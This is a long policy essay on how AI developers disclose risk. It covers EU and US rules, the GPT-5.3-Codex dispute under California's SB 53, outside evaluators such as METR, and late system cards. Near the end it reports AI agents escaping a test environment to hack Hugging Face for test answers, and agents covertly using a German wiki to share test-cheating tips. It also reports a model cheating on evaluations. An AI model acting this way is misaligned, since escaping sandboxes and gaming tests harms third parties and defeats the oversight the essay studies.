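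Each signatory to the code writes a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Signatories publish summaries of these documents where the summaries are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of a fuller framework. OpenAI also publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards.

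Europe has a better rule on updating than California does. OpenAI commits in its framework to revise a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident. It will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. The European rule is the closest AI law comes to the duty to revise a drug label, but the revised report goes to the AI Office, and deployers and users may never see the change.

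Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to request information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures that reduce a risk, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that developers also face fines for answering the AI Office's requests with incomplete or misleading information.

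None of the listed powers explicitly lets the AI Office rewrite a public warning. It might be able to require a clearer warning by ordering a developer to reduce a risk, but the Commission does not mention that use. The AI Office can obtain much of the evidence that a drug regulator would want, but it lacks a drug regulator's final say over the text. It prefers to start with informal discussions with the developer, called "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers only if those fail. These talks may well improve a risk report, but outsiders will find it hard to tell, as they do with the FDA's confidential letters to drug companies.

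| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a transparency report on each new model | Safety framework and a transparency report on each new model | Summaries, where the code calls for them |
| What officials receive | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | Framework and model reports; more documents and model access on request |
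| What triggers a new or revised model report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Release, or evidence that undermines the case for accepting the risks |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The US executive order of June 2026

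The federal government has no equivalent of these laws. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order requires federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and to decide which models are capable enough to need attention. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

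Participation is voluntary. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order as ruling out any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The order formalised an existing practice. The consultancy EY notes that several developers had agreed in May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, early access to their models.

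The terms these firms describe cover access, testing and the choice of early users, but give officials no say over what a developer tells the public about risk. A government tester could still persuade a company to add a warning, but the company could refuse and release the model anyway. A developer may also be unable to publish what it learns from a classified test, so officials could learn more about hacking risks without the public learning any more from the system card.

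Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. But Congress might also weaken the existing rules. In the same week as the order, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward a draft Great American AI Act (discussed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the draft would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt some state AI laws. SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms, so a federal act that blocked it without imposing similar duties would let developers decide whether to disclose these risks at all. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes a national framework that builds on the state laws.

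### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 turns a company's own safety framework into a legal standard. The first public test came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first to reach a "High" level of hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by omitting a safeguard that its framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

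The rules came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each dangerous capability, a table lists the harm that could follow and the safeguards OpenAI must apply. At the High level for hacking, it requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. But the harm it describes is from a model that evades OpenAI's internal controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

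OpenAI based its defence on that phrase. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

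OpenAI's interpretation is not absurd, since it fits the purpose of the safeguards. They exist to stop a model from evading its developer's controls, and the framework links that danger to autonomy. But the plain wording favours the critics, and anyone who looked up the required safeguards would have reached the Midas Project's conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the same reading in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, although it added the word "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

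OpenAI also needed to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The same card reports that CAISI's testers saw the model making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes the lack of evidence for autonomy less reassuring, though it does not establish that the model could run an attack without human direction. OpenAI was also inconsistent about the burden of proof, since it treated the model as High in hacking capability because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had not found proof of autonomy.

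The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan wrote about the dispute again for Fortune in July and mentioned no action by the attorney general. OpenAI's interpretation stands in practice unless the state or a court rejects it.

### When a company writes its own standard

The FDA reads a drug company's draft label before it takes effect. A reviewer with similar authority over the Preparedness Framework could have asked in 2025 whether the safeguard depended on autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to answer before it had a model to release. Instead, OpenAI published its answer on the day it released the model, when one of the two readings of the framework would have put the company in breach of its own rules.

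SB 53 does little to discourage this. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. It requires a company to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but the company can argue that this duty does not apply if it describes the change as a clarification of what it always meant.

The law also rewards vagueness. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer that promises a specific safeguard can be fined for omitting it, whereas one that promises "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to catch breaking its promise. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that OpenAI's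 document left the company free to adopt no mitigations. Even if the text does allow this, the framework has affected what OpenAI does. In August 2026 the company paused some internal work on its Astra model after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document does not contain the disputed line about misalignment safeguards. It defines its top level of hacking ability almost exactly as the Preparedness Framework defines the Critical level, but it lacks the instruction to halt development until adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and the company presents material updates to board members for oversight.

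The European code covers subjects that the Preparedness Framework does not track, such as harmful manipulation, and a company that operates in both Europe and California may reasonably want one separate document for both sets of rules. OpenAI says it still uses the Preparedness Framework, but its more specific promises are now outside the document that SB 53 most clearly obliges it to follow. In February Nolan described the company's safety commitments as legally binding in California, and by July she was calling the Preparedness Framework voluntary. The ban on misleading statements applies to any statement about managing catastrophic risk, so it still covers what OpenAI says about that framework. But a company can avoid the ban by openly changing its policy.

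### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In July 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

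On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, particularly consumer protection and data privacy statutes (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Those laws are older and broader than SB 53, but they do not specify in advance what a developer must disclose about a dangerous model.

Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security standards throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Either rule would have been relevant to the Hugging Face hack, which happened before one of the two models had been released.

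Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, objected that such rules could become a "moat" that protects established developers from smaller rivals. OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. The objection is weaker while the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though Kimura was partly worried that they would later be extended to others. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

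Better monitoring would give developers more evidence of danger to include in warnings. But under the changes Fortune describes, developers would still write their own frameworks and risk reports, and nobody in the state government would be responsible for approving either.

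## How much control outside evaluators have over what is published

AI developers sometimes let an outside evaluator read the evidence behind what they publish about risk. The evaluator can then tell the public whether the developer's account is fair, if the developer lets it publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, usually describes the terms it worked under, so outsiders can compare what different developers allowed.

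A developer may have three powers over an outside evaluator's report. It can check the text for secrets and remove them. It can veto the evaluator's conclusions or the whole report. It can also deny the evaluator future access to its internal systems if it dislikes the report. Only the veto is full editorial control, meaning the power to decide what the report contains or whether it is published, but the other two can have similar effects. Removing secrets can also remove the evidence for a conclusion, which leaves readers little reason to believe it, and an evaluator that fears losing access may leave out a criticism before anyone objects to it.

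METR depends on developers more for access than for money. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can also test some released models without the developer's permission. Three of the 15 model evaluations it lists had no company involvement, all of Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen). But outside evaluators can't study a company's unreleased models or internal incidents without the company's cooperation.

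### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR explained in a footnote that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, not as approval of conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public.

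OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Under that right, OpenAI could have blocked two of METR's judgements unless the material behind them had become public. METR's view that the model was not far ahead of existing ones relied partly on test scores OpenAI had shared, and its view of the model's misbehaviour relied partly on internal incidents OpenAI had told it about. Without those judgements, readers would have had little except measurements that METR itself did not consider robust.

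OpenAI seems to have kept to the informal understanding. The published post reports that METR caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, a finding that a company might well have preferred to leave out. But METR also concluded that the model had not reached the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls Critical, so the understanding was not tested by a finding that could have delayed the release.

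The cuts to an earlier report look minor too. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, recommends that evaluators' reports describe the system tested, the resources used and the checks on validity, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It does not propose who should decide whether such a concern is justified, and a month later OpenAI made that decision itself for GPT-5.6 Sol.

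### Two reviews of one risk report

Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe, and in February 2026 it asked METR to criticise the argument. METR received the unredacted draft on 11 February and asked the company more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic a draft of its criticisms on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then wrote a second review and published both reviews on 12 March.

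Anthropic planned to remove five passages from the public version. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the evaluator judged these redactions by four criteria:

- the general nature and extent of what Anthropic removed
- whether METR agreed with the reason Anthropic gave publicly
- whether the redaction struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency
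- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

Anthropic labelled four of its five redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It would have described the fifth as also protecting the company's operational security. METR accepted that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

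These criteria address a weakness in California's SB 53, which requires developers to justify their redactions to readers who cannot check the justification because they cannot see what was removed. Someone who has read the full text can at least tell those readers whether the justification is accurate.

The criteria do not cover evidence that a company left out of its report from the start, because there is nothing to redact. METR learned information from Anthropic in private messages and did not assess whether the report should have included it. The same gap appeared in METR's review of another Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, there were no specific redactions to comment on, yet the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence.

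METR could publish some of what it learned privately. Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR included this in its review and added that it now thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have undetected problems.

#### What changed between the versions

METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review because Anthropic had revised the report. One significant issue was that Anthropic's main argument considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals. The other was that the report did not state clearly what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR's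 overall verdict in both reviews was that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

METR recommends the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. This is sensible, since someone who read only the second would see a better report and fewer complaints, with the company's original mistakes described only in an appendix. In the drug cases, rejected drafts mostly became public years later through lawsuits and investigations, whereas METR published its criticism of Anthropic's first draft within about a month of receiving it.

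Anthropic did not accept every correction, and METR could not change the text itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to argue that the model could not yet do a junior researcher's job. It wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR considered Anthropic's sentence somewhat overstated, though it rated this a minor issue and could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had created. METR noted in its second review that the sentence was still in the March version.

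#### The veto Anthropic did not use

Anthropic also had a general veto over METR's review. METR attributed this to the process being a pilot and wanted future checks to cover redactions only. The check led METR to make one change, rewording a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic's training had changed since the previous model.

METR was harsher in May, when it published its review of the section of the February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that a model might automate research and development in any field. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A company that wanted only endorsements would have had good reason to stop working with METR then, but Anthropic gave it more access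 later that year.

### A report that companies could leave but not edit

In the same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger that AI agents used inside AI companies might start operating without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response. The companies "had no editorial control", METR wrote in a thread that appears in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

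The companies had other ways to influence the report. Any company could withdraw for any reason before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not announce the departure. This gave each company something close to a veto over its own part of the report. Readers therefore cannot rule out that another company took part and left because it disliked what METR had found.

METR was unusually frank about depending on good relations with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it disclosed a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

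Some of this is ordinary editorial caution, since careful writers avoid claims that are hard to defend. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because a business choosing between two developers' models would want to know which company controls its own agents better, and METR was better placed than almost anyone to tell it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. METR may publish its conclusions freely, except for sensitive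 information, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026).

METR's next major report showed how much such exceptions can cover. From August to October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about 15 interviews, examined internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR had shared its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

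Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is credible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But the same reason could apply to almost any good evidence on the subject.

The company's control over access also mattered during the project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that split. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

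In late November, a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. Anthropic would not give it the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White, who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

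| METR publication, 2026 | What the developer could remove | Could it block conclusions? | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, March | Sensitive information | Yes, through a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Any non-public information about itself | No, but it could withdraw silently | Some supporting detail |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Confidential information | Yes, if they depended on non-public information | Nothing that changed conclusions or tone |
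| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November | Any non-public information | METR shared its main conclusions freely | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic interfered least with the text in March, when it held a veto, and removed the most in November, when METR could state its main conclusions freely. This is partly because the November text dealt with the speed of the company's research, which is more of a trade secret than the argument that a model is safe, the subject in March. Still, the difference suggests that an evaluator's independence can't be judged only by whether the developer can veto its conclusions.

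### Whether readers can rely on the evaluator's judgement

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI evaluation is ready for people to trust an evaluator's verdict when the evidence stays secret, as they trust auditors without seeing a company's full accounts. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. METR's November report supports her argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain. Other experts might reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

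SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke, too few staff, and social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant. METR discloses such ties itself. In November, for instance, it revealed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

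Gyges is right about authority, but that doesn't make METR's access worthless. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

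The public sentence accurately gave Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubt. Outsiders know this because METR had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

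### Government testers and drug reviewers

Government institutes also test models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute publishes some of its own results, including an evaluation, cited in OpenAI's playbook, in which its experts found a single method of attack that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. By contrast, OpenAI reported the US testing body CAISI's findings on GPT-5.3-Codex in the model's system card. A developer that reports a tester's finding chooses the wording and what to put next to it. An institute that publishes its own findings can avoid this, but readers cannot tell from an unflattering result what else the developer may have asked it to leave out.

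An FDA reviewer has much more power than METR, because a company that withholds its data cannot sell the drug. The reviewer can also dispute a sentence before any doctor reads it. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for weeks when METR published its reviews, and Anthropic could keep the survey sentence without anyone's consent.

METR has an advantage over FDA reviewers because it can disagree in public. The labels Schwartz and Woloshin examined showed that FDA reviewers' doubts often stay in the agency's files, and the agency's letters proposing new warnings for a single drug are confidential. Anyone who reads METR's first review of the Opus 4.6 report can see which of Anthropic's claims the reviewer thought were weak and compare them with the version the company wrote afterward.

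## AI warnings that were weakened, late or missing

METR compared Anthropic's sabotage report with an earlier draft, but outsiders can rarely do this with an AI company's warnings. They can see that a notice has disappeared or that a system card came late, but neither proves that the company softened a warning. That depends on what the company knew at the time. For most AI models, the company holds that evidence, though the states' lawsuits against OpenAI may reveal some of it.

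### Disclaimers in medical answers

Chatbots have sometimes told people who ask about their health that a chatbot is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models did this. Between February and April 2025, they tested models released since 2022 on 1,500 medical images and 500 questions based on common online searches, on subjects from drug interactions to mental health. Each model received each item three times. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

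| Models released in | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer | Results behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | Three models, from 6% to 16.5% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2025 | 0.97% | None for GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, about 2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The decline in disclaimers is convincing for OpenAI's models, whose rate fell from 26.3% to zero. The smooth fall across the industry is less convincing, because the 2022 figure comes from one model and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average. For images, Sharma and colleagues reported a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached a disclaimer to between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type, and the average rate across the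 four 2025 models is about 10%.

Other researchers have found much higher rates. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test of ten newer models on low back pain, 207 of 250 text answers had a disclaimer, but only 14 of 50 answers about images did. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* gives a rate of 96.9% for GPT-4o on children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found at most 11.7% for the same model on mammograms.

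Different definitions of a disclaimer probably explain some of this. In *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B*, ChatGPT-3.5 advised people to consult a doctor or other health professional in 61.4% of its answers. It stated that it was not a doctor, or could not diagnose or treat, in only 10.8% of its answers about clinical practice. The later studies therefore don't refute the decline, but they make it unsafe to say that medical disclaimers have vanished.

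It is also unclear why the disclaimers declined where they did. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause because developers do not publish the relevant design decisions. A company may have removed the disclaimers on purpose, or they may have disappeared as a side effect of training models to answer more directly. A developer could also argue that better models need less of a warning, and in the image tests the more accurate models did tend to include fewer disclaimers. That would be a good argument if the developer had first shown that dangerous errors were now rare, as the EAGLES trial did for varenicline's psychiatric risk. Nothing in the study suggests that any developer removed disclaimers on that basis, or shows that one knew of a risk and hid it.

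The missing disclaimer was also a weak warning because it didn't include an error rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached it to 80.7% of answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can lead to poisoning. Telling a person with chest pain to call an ambulance is more useful than the disclaimer, but Sharma and colleagues would not have counted it.

### System cards that came late or not at all

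Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page report on 16 April. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the company added a mention of outside testers 12 days later but did not name them.

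British lawmakers later called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Fortune, 2025). Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller report once the model left its preview stage. It has a point about the commitments, because its pledge at a 2024 summit in Seoul did not clearly set launch day as the deadline.

But Google's statement that it had finished testing before the launch implies that it had results for three weeks while the public used the model without seeing them. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suspected that the tests were unfinished. He also suggested, in posts quoted by Fortune, that Google might have a new policy of withholding results until full release. Either would be a reason to criticise the launch, but not evidence that Google weakened a warning, because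 nobody outside Google knows whether the early results revealed a danger.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". That is a sensible reason to skip tests for new catastrophic abilities but a poor reason to omit the rest of a system card, because a business building a product on GPT-4.1 needs to know how the model handles a suicidal user whether or not a stronger model exists.

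xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that July without a card and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. It published one in August.

| Model | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 2026 |
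| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, to developers | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |

Google has since published its risk documents more regularly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate account of severe risks, came out in the same month as the model. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives only its month of publication, so readers cannot tell from it whether the card was available on launch day.

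OpenAI published its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on the day of release, but it published no card for GPT-5.4 Pro, the more powerful version released with it. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, such as cyberattacks. OpenAI's reasoning, set out for an earlier Pro version, was that results for the ordinary version are "strong proxies" because Pro is the same underlying model with more computing power applied to each answer.

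This reasoning works better for some risks than for others. Extra computing power may not change how a model responds to a request for self-harm methods, but it can help the model find software flaws. OpenAI appears to have accepted this by the time it released GPT-5.5. In that model's card, OpenAI still relies mainly on results for the ordinary version, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect a risk.

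xAI's record is the most uneven. It published a card with Grok 4.1 on launch day, then dated the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) four weeks after developers got access to that model, if the launch date in AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* is right. By July xAI belonged to SpaceX and used the name SpaceXAI. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that it launched Grok 4.5 with no safety documentation, and the card followed five days later. If California's SB 53 covers these two models, and the company published nothing else that met the law's release-day deadline, both reports were late.

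SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) came out five days after the model launched. The delay was short, but customers could have used the information. Without its usual safeguards, the model scored 80.4% on a test of reproducing and exploiting known software flaws, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.5. The company states that the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. The card does cover safety, including refusals to help with self-harm, but a company that sees it mainly as a guide to the model's uses has little reason to delay a launch until the card is ready.

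### ChatGPT's content warnings and its rules on self-harm

In February 2025 OpenAI removed some of the orange warning boxes that ChatGPT displayed when a conversation might break the company's rules. TechCrunch reported that users had seen them in conversations about subjects such as depression and violent fiction. An OpenAI employee said the change was meant to reduce unexplained refusals, and a spokesperson said it did not affect the model's answers.

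These boxes, which many people called warnings, flagged messages that might violate a policy, not ways the product might harm users. Somebody who wrote about feeling depressed and got an orange box learned nothing about the risks of confiding in a chatbot, and may have felt rebuked. Removing the boxes was therefore not comparable to softening a drug label, unless OpenAI had evidence that they made people more careful, and it has not published any.

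Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules for how its models handle self-harm. They say the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss the subject. In May 2024, shortly before launching the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly told the model not to end such conversations but to let users feel heard and direct them to help. In February 2025, the parents say, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take care in risky situations.

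OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and got around its protections, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case has not yet established what caused his death or why OpenAI changed the rules.

Outsiders can check part of the claim, because OpenAI has published its rules for model behaviour since May 2024. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI still told models not to encourage or enable self-harm. There is also a good reason to continue the conversation, since a flat refusal may leave a distressed person feeling abandoned and gives them no information. But if the model keeps talking, the user depends on it to keep giving good warnings throughout.

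On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A user notice could have described this hazard, and parents would have wanted to know about it, so when OpenAI learned of it matters more than the exact wording of its rules. If its staff had good evidence before Adam's death in April 2025, OpenAI clearly omitted a warning. If they found the problem only afterwards, OpenAI may have disclosed it reasonably quickly. Documents from the lawsuit could show when OpenAI knew, but the public record so far does not.

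### Late notice to people outside OpenAI

People who never use a model may also need a warning about it. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German site about programming, as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the episode in September, after Reuters reported it.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the episode for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but did not say when it had learned of the episode. It considered the episode similar to others it had already disclosed, and it fairly pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. No US law required disclosure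 either. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The allegation that OpenAI deliberately kept quiet rests on anonymous staff, though their account fits the researchers' finding that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI.

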